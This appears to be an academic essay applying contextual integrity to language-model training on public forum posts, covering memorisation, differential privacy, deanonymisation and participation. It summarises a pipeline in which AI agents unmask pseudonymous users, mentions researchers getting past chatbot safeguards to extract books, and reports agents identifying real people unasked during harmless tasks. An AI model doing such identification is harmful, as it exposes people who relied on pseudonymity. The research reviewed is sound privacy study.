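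Anyone can run those models without safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less of a book. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

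A model is much less likely to store all of the woman's forum post than all of Harry Potter. Fans have copied and quoted Harry Potter all over the web, while her post may occur only once in the training data.

### Personal details and ordinary use

A model can still repeat a short string from an obscure text. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) manually confirmed 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) in the Pile, a large public training dataset. They then gave several Pythia models the words that preceded each one. A model with 6.9 billion parameters repeated 13.6% of the details exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but fewer than 5% of the phone numbers. Even a model with 160 million parameters repeated 2.7%.

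Some apparent leaks are guesses. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can invent a well-formed email address that never appeared in its training data, so it checked outputs against 86,689 addresses known to be in the data. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports leaks mainly where the prompt already overlapped heavily with the leaked detail. Given someone's full name, for example, a model might guess their Gmail address.

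Subramani and colleagues did not control for such guesses, but *Leak It* (2026) did. The paper tested Pythia 6.9B on 300 documents that each contained an email address, with 32 attempts per document. The model reproduced the address at least once for 26.7% of the documents. That share fell to 21.3% when the paper excluded addresses that the model also produced after an unrelated lead-in. For email addresses and phone numbers together, the rate was 35.8% in code and 12.1% in prose. Brown and colleagues' programmer, who put contact details on GitHub for people interested in the code, is therefore in the riskier group.

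In all these tests, the person extracting the detail already had the text leading up to it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested what models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract anything. They gave three models everyday sentences that did not occur in the training data, then searched that data for what the models wrote next. At most 3 in 10,000 outputs were exact copies of a training passage of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the beginning of a training document, the rate was between 14 and 52 in 10,000. In three of four comparisons, models given no prompt or a single common word reproduced about as much training text as under deliberate extraction, but most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates.

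A stranger who asks a chatbot about antidepressants is therefore very unlikely to receive the woman's post. But a popular chatbot answers many questions. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a million answers would include 300 long passages from the training data, though many might be impersonal text such as software licences.

### A repeated post as a flow of information

Suppose one of those passages comes from the support forum. A user asks a chatbot about feeling empty, and part of the answer is three sentences from the woman's post, including the one about not having told her husband. On the forum, the user would have seen her nickname, the date and the replies, and would have understood that she was writing to people with the same illness. In the chatbot's answer, he may not realise that a real person wrote the words. As in any output to a user, the recipient and the transmission principle have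 changed, even if the original page is still online. If the woman deletes the post, the forum stops showing it, but the model may keep repeating it. The developer cannot simply look up the post in the weights and erase it because, as Lemley and Cooper explain, even the people who build a model typically don't know where it holds a particular piece of information.

If a model repeats a text without its author's name, the omission may protect her, since a few anonymous sentences are less dangerous than the same sentences under a nickname her friends recognise. But a phone number can identify someone by itself. In *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini describe a man, Peter W., who gave his number alongside technical documents in a report to the government. GPT-2 memorized the number and could supply it to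 anyone. He presumably expected calls from people who had read the report and had a question about it, but someone who gets the number from GPT-2 may not know the report exists.

GPT-2's training data also included a log of several thousand chat messages in which a few people discussed sensitive political topics. They probably did not know that anyone had recorded them. Whoever published the log had already broken a norm, and a model that repeated it would worsen the breach by exposing the messages to more people.

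Some repetition breaks no norm. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, it reproduced passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Preachers and politicians generally want people to repeat their words. But the fan-fiction writers who agreed that nobody should repost a whole story would have a clear complaint against a model that reproduced one. A memorization rate counts a Bible verse and a confession alike, so it doesn't measure how many norms a model has broken.

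### The comparison with search engines

For decades, search engines have copied forum posts in bulk and shown excerpts to strangers. They expose the woman's post much more reliably than a language model does. Someone who searches for a distinctive phrase from it may find the whole page, while a model will probably never repeat it. If forum members accept search engines, objecting to a model that does the same thing less often may seem inconsistent.

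A search engine sends people to the forum, though, where they can see the date and the replies. The woman also keeps some control. If she edits or deletes the post, the link leads to the new version or stops working, and the search engine can correct its excerpt when it next visits the page. A model that has memorized the post still repeats the version it trained on.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also contrast language models with Google Books. In 2015, an American appeals court held that Google could scan books for a searchable database and show the public short snippets. It rejected the plaintiffs' argument that hackers might break into the database and take entire books. With some language models, people can recover parts of books through the product itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues doubt that many readers will do this, because there are easier ways to pirate a book, but they think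 the possibility complicates the comparison.

The comparison to search works better when a chatbot looks up a page while answering and quotes it with a link. The chatbot is then acting as a search engine, whatever its weights contain, so it seems fair to judge it by the norms for search.

Search engines may break norms as well. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini compare a model's repetition of public data to doxxing, in which someone gathers another person's scattered details and publishes them where they are easy to find. Doxxing can cause harm even if every detail was already available, and they see similar dangers in image search. Under contextual integrity, search engines may benefit from the presumption in favor of entrenched norms, provided that people who post have come to accept search engines. A language model would have to be justified separately. If people have never accepted some kinds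 of search, comparing models to search engines shows only that search companies have done something wrong too.

### Removing duplicates and filtering output

Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from the training data, as OpenAI says it does. Carlini and colleagues report results that support this, but they also found that models memorize some passages with only a few copies. Software that looks for identical pages may miss copies of a post quoted in other members' replies. Developers also repeat some material deliberately. Google drew more heavily on better sources for VaultGemma's training data, and a single document could appear up to seven times.

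An output filter acts later, checking a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Lemley and Cooper note that such a filter can withhold a text the model has memorized. This stops the flow to the user, which matters most to the woman, but the filter does not protect downloaded copies of the model, whose weights still hold the text. Ahmed and colleagues' results show that the safeguards on commercial products can also fail. A filter that blocks only exact matches will miss a version with a few changed words.

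Filters that recognise training text also give a developer a reason to keep its dataset after training, because the filter needs the text, or a coded version of it, to compare with the model's answers. Barmina and colleagues' search index for one training dataset took up 52 terabytes.

A filter can instead look for patterns, such as anything that resembles a phone number. But the pattern is the same whether the number belongs to a restaurant that wants customers to call or to Peter W., and the norm depends on why someone published the number.

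### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Imagine that a developer trains once on a dataset D and once on D′, which is identical except that it lacks the record containing the woman's post. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

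P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. For example, S could be all the models that would repeat her sentence in answer to a certain question. The number ε, or epsilon, limits how much her record can raise the probability of getting such a model, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both were zero, her record would make no difference at all, but then neither would anyone else's and the model could learn nothing.

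The table shows the limit for an outcome that would have a one-in-a-billion chance without her record, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance with her record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a billion |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a billion |
| 3 | 20 | 20 in a billion |
| 8 | 2,981 | About 3 in a million |

The usual way to meet this limit is to alter the weight update. The developer calculates a gradient for each record separately, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the average:

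new weights = old weights − η × (average of the shortened gradients + noise)

Shortening keeps one unusual post from pulling the weights far in its own direction, and the noise helps to hide whatever pull remains.

Google used this method for all of the initial training of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. When Google tested the model on roughly a million samples of training text, it detected no exact or approximate memorization, although it had detected some in every ordinary Gemma model.

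VaultGemma performed much worse than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. On an easier set of science questions, the scores were 51.8% and 71.3%. Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The loss of general knowledge is expected because the method suppresses facts that occur in few records, and a fact about an obscure river may be as rare as one about an obscure person.

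Accepting weaker privacy does not necessarily recover much of the lost accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small fine-tuned Llama model scored 90.1% on a news classification test without differential privacy, 75.3% with ε at 3, and 77.1% with the weaker privacy of ε at 8. Private training can also need much more computing power. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) explains that shortening each record's gradient separately interferes with the way specialised chips speed up training, unless engineers work around this.

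The protection also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. If the woman's post appeared in seven sequences, the limit on their combined effect would be a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, instead of 7.4 for a single sequence. A member who wrote hundreds of posts would have an even weaker guarantee. Carlini and colleagues describe differential privacy as ineffective for text with many duplicates. Cummings and colleagues write that many large deployments, in all kinds of data analysis, have chosen parameters that provide "little if any meaningful privacy".

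### People outside the guarantee

Because of these drawbacks, many researchers use differential privacy only at the end of training. They start with a model trained on web data in the ordinary way, then fine-tune it privately on sensitive records such as medical data or personal messages. The result can be almost as accurate as a model trained without any privacy protection.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that this gives the people in the web data no protection. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' chat messages with a strong privacy guarantee (ε = 0.1) and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. Peter W. tries the model and finds that it completes his phone number. The company can truthfully tell him that its guarantee covers the chat messages and that his number came from the web. They write that the only explanation is that his data was not in the dataset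 "considered worth protecting".

This approach builds the public/private binary into a technical method. The inequality applies only to the records the developer chooses, and the developer excludes the web data by labelling it "public". Peter W.'s chat message about lunch would therefore get the strictest protection, while his phone number in the web data would get none.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that companies would struggle to explain the guarantee better, because people already find differential privacy difficult and dividing their data into two tiers makes it more confusing. They also worry that people who feel misled will stop trusting differential privacy even where organisations apply it to all the data they collect, as in the US census. They suggest pretraining on carefully curated sources or on data whose owners have agreed to this use, much as Brown and colleagues would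 train only on text that people intended for the public. But they acknowledge that the value of pretraining currently seems to come mostly from huge, uncurated collections.

VaultGemma partly answers their objection, because its guarantee covers the web data as well.

### Would a model that repeated nothing satisfy the theory?

If a developer overcame the loss in performance and built a leading chatbot that never repeated anything distinctive from anyone's post, no user would receive the woman's words, and nobody could recover them from the weights. This would remove the flow of information that departs furthest from her original post and strengthen the comparison with a discreet reader.

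Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about a dataset, but the developer must collect the dataset first, so it would still have copied her post. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as an ordinary Gemma 2 model. Her post would still have gone to a company that offered her no support in return and used it to build a product. A hospital clerk who reads patients' notes out of curiosity does something wrong even if the clerk never repeats them.

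The developer might answer that its model would be almost the same without her post, so she has lost nothing. This is a good answer to a complaint about her post alone. But the developer could say the same to every member, even though the model learned how people describe depression from all of their posts together. The members could still object as a group to a company using their forum this way. Cummings and colleagues say that differential privacy measures only part of privacy, and that collecting less data and telling people how an organisation uses it are separate concerns.

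Repeating nothing would therefore not be enough for a model to satisfy contextual integrity. An evaluator would still need to judge whether the developer should have copied the posts and whether training was an acceptable use of them.

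## Can a model breach a norm without repeating anything?

Suppose the woman on the support forum mentions over five years that she works nights on a children's ward, lives in a town whose only cinema has closed, and has twins who started school in the year of a flood. She never gives her name. By combining these remarks, a language model could work out her job, her town and perhaps her identity without repeating a sentence she wrote. If her husband asked the model, he would learn what she had decided not to tell him. An evaluator would have to decide whether the norms for the facts she shared also cover facts inferred from them.

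### The data food chain

Nissenbaum had long objected to companies combining scattered public facts. In 2019 she compared what they can conclude from the combination to a food chain, in which some organisms live off others lower down. In a data food chain, facts of a higher order are a function of facts of a lower order:

derived fact = f(fact 1, fact 2, …)

She takes one example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party says that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and says that he was the first person whose confession the priest heard. Anyone who heard both remarks can deduce that this guest is a murderer, although neither man said so.

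In the 1980s, American officials did something similar with computers, matching lists of welfare recipients against lists of federal employees to find fraud. Alarmed by the practice, Congress passed a law on computer matching in 1988. Later, the retailer Target analysed customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. This shocked people partly because the purchases seemed unrelated to pregnancy.

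Gavison's guest can make the inference by logic alone, while a retailer needs statistics about many other customers. Statistical patterns can also reveal facts about people who are not in the original data. For example, a model trained on the support forum might learn how people with depression tend to write, and an employer might use it to look for signs of depression in job applicants' letters, even if the applicants had never visited the forum. Differential privacy would not prevent this, since it leaves patterns across many posts intact.

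### Do norms travel up the chain?

Many companies assume that if they hold data legitimately, they may treat whatever they derive from it on the same terms. Nissenbaum imagines a medical insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's data, including users' weight, step counts and eating habits. On this assumption, the insurer could apply the loose rules for step counts to its predictions about users' heart health, even though people expect strict confidentiality when a clinic diagnoses heart disease.

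Nissenbaum argues that being able to derive a fact does not settle which norms apply to it. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then Facebook commits a prima facie violation by working it out from the user's network of friends. It makes no difference that Facebook already had the list of friends. In the Target case, the two flows might look like this:

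(subject: a customer; sender: the customer; recipient: the shop; information type: purchases; transmission principle: in the course of a sale)

(subject: the same customer; sender: the shop's analysts; recipient: its marketing staff; information type: pregnancy; transmission principle: without her knowledge)

The second sender is debatable, since the analysts and the marketing staff work for the same company. *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2025), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, treats an inference from a dataset as a new flow of information, typically with a new sender, such as the researcher who analysed the data. This approach works best when the conclusion reaches someone other than whoever drew it, as it does when a chatbot answers a user.

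Nissenbaum also claims that what can be inferred from information can justify tighter limits on the information itself. Americans came to support restrictions on Social Security numbers once it was clear that criminals used them for identity fraud. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, many people wanted stricter limits on government access to records of who had called whom, which had seemed less sensitive than the calls themselves. She compares such information to ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount to register.

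These examples are persuasive because each involves a single source and a known danger. Ordinary writing is harder to restrict because almost any remark could help identify somebody, and a rule against mentioning cinemas would be unreasonable. The fertilizer rule suggests a better approach because it applied to quantity. A limit on collecting one person's posts in bulk would still let members mention their town and visitors read about it.

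### Is inference a form of free thought?

Nissenbaum reports that defenders of inference who invoke the First Amendment and the right to think also appeal to the freedom to do research and to an owner's right to "use and enjoy" its data. They have a good case. Gavison's party guest cannot help drawing the conclusion, and a rule against drawing it would be a rule against thinking. Patients benefit when physicians estimate their risk of heart disease from blood pressure and smoking. Medical researchers often cannot say in advance what they will find, so requiring separate permission for each conclusion would prevent useful discoveries.

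This defence covers the guest's private conclusion, but it less clearly covers announcing it to the room. Thinking has no recipient, whereas a chatbot that tells a user where a pseudonymous writer lives has passed information to another party. The First Amendment protects speech too, but a legal right to say something does not make saying it appropriate. Someone who reveals details of a friend's troubled marriage may have broken no law, but the friend can still justifiably feel betrayed.

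A company may also act on a conclusion without telling anyone outside the company. A retailer looks for pregnant customers to treat them differently, and an insurer that predicts heart disease might raise the customer's premium. The right to think does not obviously include a right to act in these ways.

The appeal to research is stronger, but some of its supporters accept limits on it. Jane Yakowitz, a legal scholar who generally criticises privacy restrictions on research data, proposed legal and even criminal penalties for researchers who re-identify people in anonymized datasets. By that standard, a researcher could use the support forum to learn why some antidepressants stop working, but not to find out who the woman is.

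### From guessing attributes to naming people

By 2024, Staab and colleagues had shown that language models could infer personal attributes such as location, occupation and income from what people write online. A skilled investigator might have inferred just as much, but the models made the investigation much cheaper.

Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li argued in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) that researchers had paid too little attention to this kind of threat. They classified 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% concerned leakage of training data, and 43.6% concerned exposure of users' conversations, including cryptographic methods that could prevent it. Only 5.8% concerned inferring attributes from available material, and 0.2%, or two or three papers, concerned gathering scattered public facts about a person.

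Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort the papers, and it agreed with a human on 96% of a sample of 50. The count for the smallest category could easily be off by a few papers, but such errors are too small to explain the imbalance. However, a count of papers does not show which threat does more harm, and much of the period it covers predates capable chatbots. Mireshghallah and Li rely on incidents to show that the neglected threats are real. In one, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. People often use pets' names to answer account security questions.

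Identifying a person from guessed attributes requires matching those guesses to one individual. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could both infer the attributes and make the match. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then had a model summarise each user's posts without names, links or other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 incorrectly. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

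In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised each person's history. Software turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar summaries, and found the 100 accounts closest to each profile. Other models then compared those candidates, chose one or none, and gave a confidence rating. The table shows the share of people matched correctly when the method was limited to high-confidence guesses. For comparison, it includes a method adapted from an earlier study, which identified Netflix customers by matching their anonymous film ratings with public reviews.

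| Method | Matched when 90% of guesses are right | Matched when 99% of guesses are right |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then extended reasoning by models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

These people had linked their accounts publicly, so they were probably less careful than someone trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and for ethical reasons they did not try to unmask pseudonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit. They did test their agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists discussed their use of AI. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

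People who have written more are also easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. They matched 3.1% of users who mentioned only one film in both accounts and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more, with 90% of guesses correct in each case. A member with five years of posts on the support forum is therefore easier to find than one who asked a single question.

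An agent can also harm someone by guessing wrong. If it names the wrong nurse as the author of the forum posts, it reveals nothing true about her, but her employer may still believe that she is depressed. She may never have posted anything, in which case being careful about what she posted could not have protected her.

### Does the information come from training or from search?

An agent that searches the web may get its skill from training but find the facts about its target on live pages. Leaving the support forum out of the training data would then do little to protect the woman, because the agent could read the forum when somebody asked about her. Her complaint would mainly be about the search and whoever requested it.

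*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) separates what models learned in training from what they found by searching. Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. Without search, three models with downloadable weights identified between 15% and 28% of the people, so they must have learned about these people in training. The best models with search identified about 48%. The models without search only had to connect a description with a name, which they could do without reproducing any passage.

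The people in the study had publicised themselves and linked to their own web pages, so a model is much more likely to have information about them than about the woman. The result still answers part of the question, because it shows that a model can use its training data to reveal who somebody is without repeating a text. A filter that looks for copied passages would miss this.

Instructions to protect privacy helped, but less than the answers alone suggested. In a sample of interviews that at least one model had solved, the instructions reduced correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But of the answers that withheld a name, 37% came after the agent had already found it while searching, and 58% still described what made the person distinctive. Wen and Li conclude that an audit should cover what an agent retrieves as well as what it says. Contextual integrity treats retrieving and saying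 differently. An agent that finds the woman's name and withholds it resembles the nurse who recognised her neighbour and kept quiet, as long as nobody reads the agent's search records.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents carrying out harmless tasks sometimes linked records to real people without being asked, though they did so more often on request. This makes it harder for a developer to blame the user. A husband who asks an agent to identify his wife has chosen to break the forum's norms. But if someone asks only for a summary of common side effects and the summary names her anyway, the developer seems more responsible than the user.

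Forum members let strangers read about their illness on the understanding that their nicknames will hide who they are. Linking a nickname to a legal name breaks that understanding, even if every clue was on a public page.

### Predictions about the future

Some derived facts are about a person's future and may have no lower-order counterpart. For example, when SleepFM estimates that a patient will develop dementia, the patient has never known this and could not have kept it secret.

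Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about such outputs, in a study that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise. Their short scenarios varied the type of information, the recipient, and the "data distance", which is the psychological distance people perceive between themselves and what an AI system generates about them. An inference about someone's present state is closer than a prediction about their distant future. Respondents felt more ownership of closer outputs and thought it more appropriate to pass them on, especially when the information concerned identity or major life events.

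People judged predictions less acceptable than inferences about the present, even though a vague forecast reveals less about who someone is today. Perhaps they can imagine a doctor or an official needing to know about their current condition, but have no settled idea of who should know about their old age. Whatever the explanation, the result modestly supports Nissenbaum's view. If a derived fact simply inherited the norms of its source, people would find a prediction and an inference from the same records equally acceptable.

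Shore Ingber and Andalibi were surprised that people who felt resigned to losing control of their data judged these flows less appropriate overall, which is a reason not to treat resignation as consent. The scenarios described uses in the public interest, so the answers may not apply to predictions that companies use for profit.

### Blurred faces and visible groups

Inference can also harm people whom nobody identifies. Franchi and colleagues studied 25,232,608 dashboard camera images from New York City in which the supplier had blurred people's faces. They used a model that answers questions about pictures to look for food trucks in 500,000 images, checked the positive answers by hand, and used the results to train a smaller, faster model. The smaller model searched the whole collection in 36 hours on one graphics processor. At a strict setting, 90% of its detections were correct, but it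 found only half the trucks in the test images.

The median distance between a recorded food-truck violation and the nearest confident detection was 127 feet. Franchi and colleagues also asked a model to look for cyclists with boxes on their backs, and used the detections to map where food delivery workers gathered at lunchtime. About 70% of those detections were correct. Many of these workers are immigrants, and about three-quarters of the city's mobile food vendors have no permit, so the police could use such maps to decide where to issue fines.

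The experiment did not test whether anyone could identify a particular vendor. The 127-foot figure should also be read with caution, because vendors and cars with cameras are both more common on busy streets, so some detections would be near a violation by chance. An inspector can also find a food truck by walking around, but Franchi and colleagues reply that an encounter with an inspector used to be brief and face to face, so the vendor could see who was watching and respond. The images give the city a lasting record of times and places, which the vendors may not know about.

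They do not conclude that every use of the images is wrong. For example, researchers could appropriately send health authorities general statistics about food vendors. The blurring is the same in both cases, but the recipient and the type of information differ. Similarly, removing names from the support forum would protect individual members, but a model could still learn to recognise people with depression as a group.

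### Data with no evident meaning

Nissenbaum admits that her theory has difficulty with the "data primitives" at the bottom of the chain, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click or a reading from a motion sensor. She compares them to a mark in wet sand, which becomes a footprint when somebody recognises it as one, and evidence about an escaped prisoner when somebody recognises whose it is. Informational norms concern things people understand, such as a diagnosis or an address, so none of them applies to a bare pulse.

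Temperature, light and motion readings can reveal where people are in a building, and together with a list of office numbers they might reveal who they are. Yet a manufacturer of lighting and heating controls for large buildings insisted that it could not design privacy into its system, because the sensors recorded only these three things.

Other theories of privacy have the same problem. A theory based on control would require the person's consent, but Nissenbaum argues that people cannot meaningfully consent to sharing data they do not understand.

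Although a computer handles each token as a number, tokens are better understood as a way of writing text down than as data primitives, so the norms for the text should apply to them. Anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn the numbers back into the woman's post, word for word. A single token, like a single letter, usually reveals nothing about her, but the full sequence contains everything she wrote.

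Weights fit the description much better. Nobody can look at one weight and tell who or what it is about, and the same weight helps to produce answers about depression, cooking and law. But unlike a sensor reading, a weight comes from text that already had a meaning, and the whole model can produce meaningful text again. An evaluator can apply norms when a crawler copies the post and when a chatbot answers a question. When a developer publishes the weights between those two steps, it is unclear what the evaluator should enter as the information type.

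Lermen and colleagues converted each account into an embedding, a list of numbers with no name or readable word in it. Those lists alone were enough to match a quarter of the LinkedIn profiles, with 90% of guesses correct. A company that sold embeddings of forum members' histories could truthfully say that they contained no text, but its customers could still use them to find out who the members were.

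In a talk that PrivaCI (2025) summarises, Bilgesu Sumer, Isabela Maria Rosal and Ezgi Eren raised the same problem for the large-scale collection of public data. Data that are not personal or sensitive at first may become so when combined with other data. They asked whether contextual integrity needs more parameters to handle this. Nissenbaum and three colleagues had begun work on one possibility, a construct called "origin", for cases where the information type no longer gives enough protection. It might suit a small model trained only on the support forum, since an evaluator could then treat the weights as derived from members' accounts of their illness. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, the origin would be most of the public web, which would give an evaluator little help in deciding what norms apply.

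## When can a new use that breaks old norms be justified?

Training on a forum post can be justified even when it breaks an entrenched norm, if the case for it is strong enough. An evaluator judges that case by considering what Nissenbaum calls layers: the interests of the people the training affects, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context the post came from.

### Interests, values and purposes

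At the layer of interests, the evaluator works out who gains, who loses and by how much. In Nissenbaum's examples, patients want to keep their diagnoses from employers and curious strangers, but employers would like to hire the healthiest candidates, drug companies want to find likely customers, and people on a dating site might like to know which of their matches are healthy. These examples show that interests cannot settle the matter alone, because if the evaluator only added up gains and losses, the interests of enough curious daters could outweigh those of one patient.

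A new use can also be judged by how it affects values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of thought, in addition to the harm it does to people's interests. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant because of a leaked diagnosis damages her prospects and may also be treating her unjustly.

In the layer of evaluation distinctive to contextual integrity, the evaluator considers whether an information flow serves the purposes of its context. Nissenbaum credits the political scientist Priscilla Regan's work on the social value of privacy as an influence on this layer. Medical confidentiality helps doctors cure disease, since patients who fear disclosure avoid them. Sharing a patient's medical information to satisfy the curiosity of someone they are dating does not serve that purpose.

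Nissenbaum gives no formula for combining the layers. Two careful evaluators could agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts.

In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum had the evaluator compare a new practice with the established one it disrupted. By 2019 she had come across so many practices without an obvious predecessor that she no longer thought this necessary. An evaluator may learn enough to judge a practice without a comparison by describing the flow with the five parameters and going through the layers. This is useful for AI training, which defenders compare to reading and critics compare to copying. An evaluator who had to pick one of these at the start would have decided much of the case before looking at any effects.

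### The case for training

Many people benefit from models trained on public text. Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, according to research cited in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026). Some of these people have nobody else to ask at the time. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 users of sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, and one said she sometimes needed "an instant response and care" that people online did not always provide. Models trained this way also translate documents and run voice assistants. Orrù writes in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* that developers could not have built many of these systems without reusing public data for purposes nobody had foreseen.

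Access to knowledge is the main value supporting training on public information. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot what an eviction notice means, and a student can have a proof explained in their own language as many times as they like. People who could already pay for a lawyer or tutor gain less, so training may also make access to advice more equal. Researchers can use models to study illness or language across more text than anyone could read.

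The harm to any one writer is usually tiny, since the model will probably never repeat her post. Why should someone be able to withhold a text from a project that helps millions of people when that text makes no measurable difference?

This argument is weaker than it looks, because if the woman's post on the support forum makes no difference to the model, the public loses nothing when the developer leaves it out. To show a real loss, the developer has to consider the posts together. A model trained without any first-hand accounts of depression might give worse answers to depressed people, which would be a serious loss. But if the developer counts the benefits of all the posts, it also has to count the objections of everyone who wrote them.

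### The case against

The money from training goes to far fewer people than the benefits do. Reddit's members write its posts, and Reddit sells access to those posts. According to press reports collected in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the part of Reddit's revenue that includes data licensing had risen 24% in a year to $35 million by July 2025, and a later report put its agreement with OpenAI at around $70 million. The paper does not count what members received. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees felt betrayed by such deals: "I create content, and they sold mine."

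Profit alone does not make a use wrong, since publishers also profit from memoirs. Profit matters more when the people who supplied the material could not refuse. A forum member who objects to training can stop posting, but she then loses the support she came for, and her earlier posts have already shaped existing models. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* suggests a collective remedy, in which people pressure AI companies by withholding or redirecting the data they generate. That might work for programmers or photographers, but it is a lot to ask of people with depression, who would have to stop talking to one another. *Good Question!* (2026), a paper on contributions to online public goods, gives another reason for doubt, arguing that in practice AI companies have had leverage over contributors rather than the reverse.

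The gravest harms fall on a few people, such as a writer whose husband learns about her illness from a chatbot. Developers try to prevent this. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data they picked up incidentally, even when a user asks for it. If this works, such harms become rarer, but a harm that could end the woman's marriage can still weigh heavily against small benefits, such as saving many users a few minutes each.

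### Do people contribute less?

A context cannot serve its purposes if people stop taking part in it, so judging whether a new use serves those purposes depends partly on evidence about participation. People might post less because they object to training, or because chatbots now answer the questions that used to bring them to a site. Most studies look at what happened when chatbots arrived, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of objections to training.

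The best evidence about objections comes from Unsplash, a website for free stock photographs. In the summer of 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 images that companies could use to train AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert and four colleagues, compares 8,298 contributors whose images were in the dataset with 3,754 whose images were not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, those with images in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new images than the others and were slightly more likely to leave the site. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs.

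Competition from image generators cannot easily explain this result, because the decline began before they were widely available and both groups later faced the same competition. The photographers do not seem to have moved their work elsewhere either, since their activity on Instagram did not change significantly. But Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. They were also less likely to delete the images in the dataset, which would be surprising if they were trying to withdraw their work. The release had a modest effect on the collection as a whole, reducing the variety of new images by an estimated 4% over three years.

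Evidence from the social network X is much weaker. In October 2024 X announced terms that allowed it to train AI on users' posts. For a master's thesis, *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics*, Liu (2026) examined 7,522 posts by artists, developers and scholars who often discussed AI or copyright. The artists and other creators posted more in early November, then less than before the announcement, and they wrote roughly three-quarters of the posts about leaving X. However, the whole group posted slightly more in the last month of the study (2,148 posts) than in the month before the announcement (2,038). The American presidential election, also in early November, could explain both the surge in posting and some of the departures.

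On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024, according to figures Pang and colleagues cite. Objections to training may have contributed, since members protested in 2024 when the site made a deal with OpenAI. But a programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't need to post the question, whatever they think about training. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) adds that people who contribute little to Stack Overflow may lack the capacity to do more, rather than the motivation.

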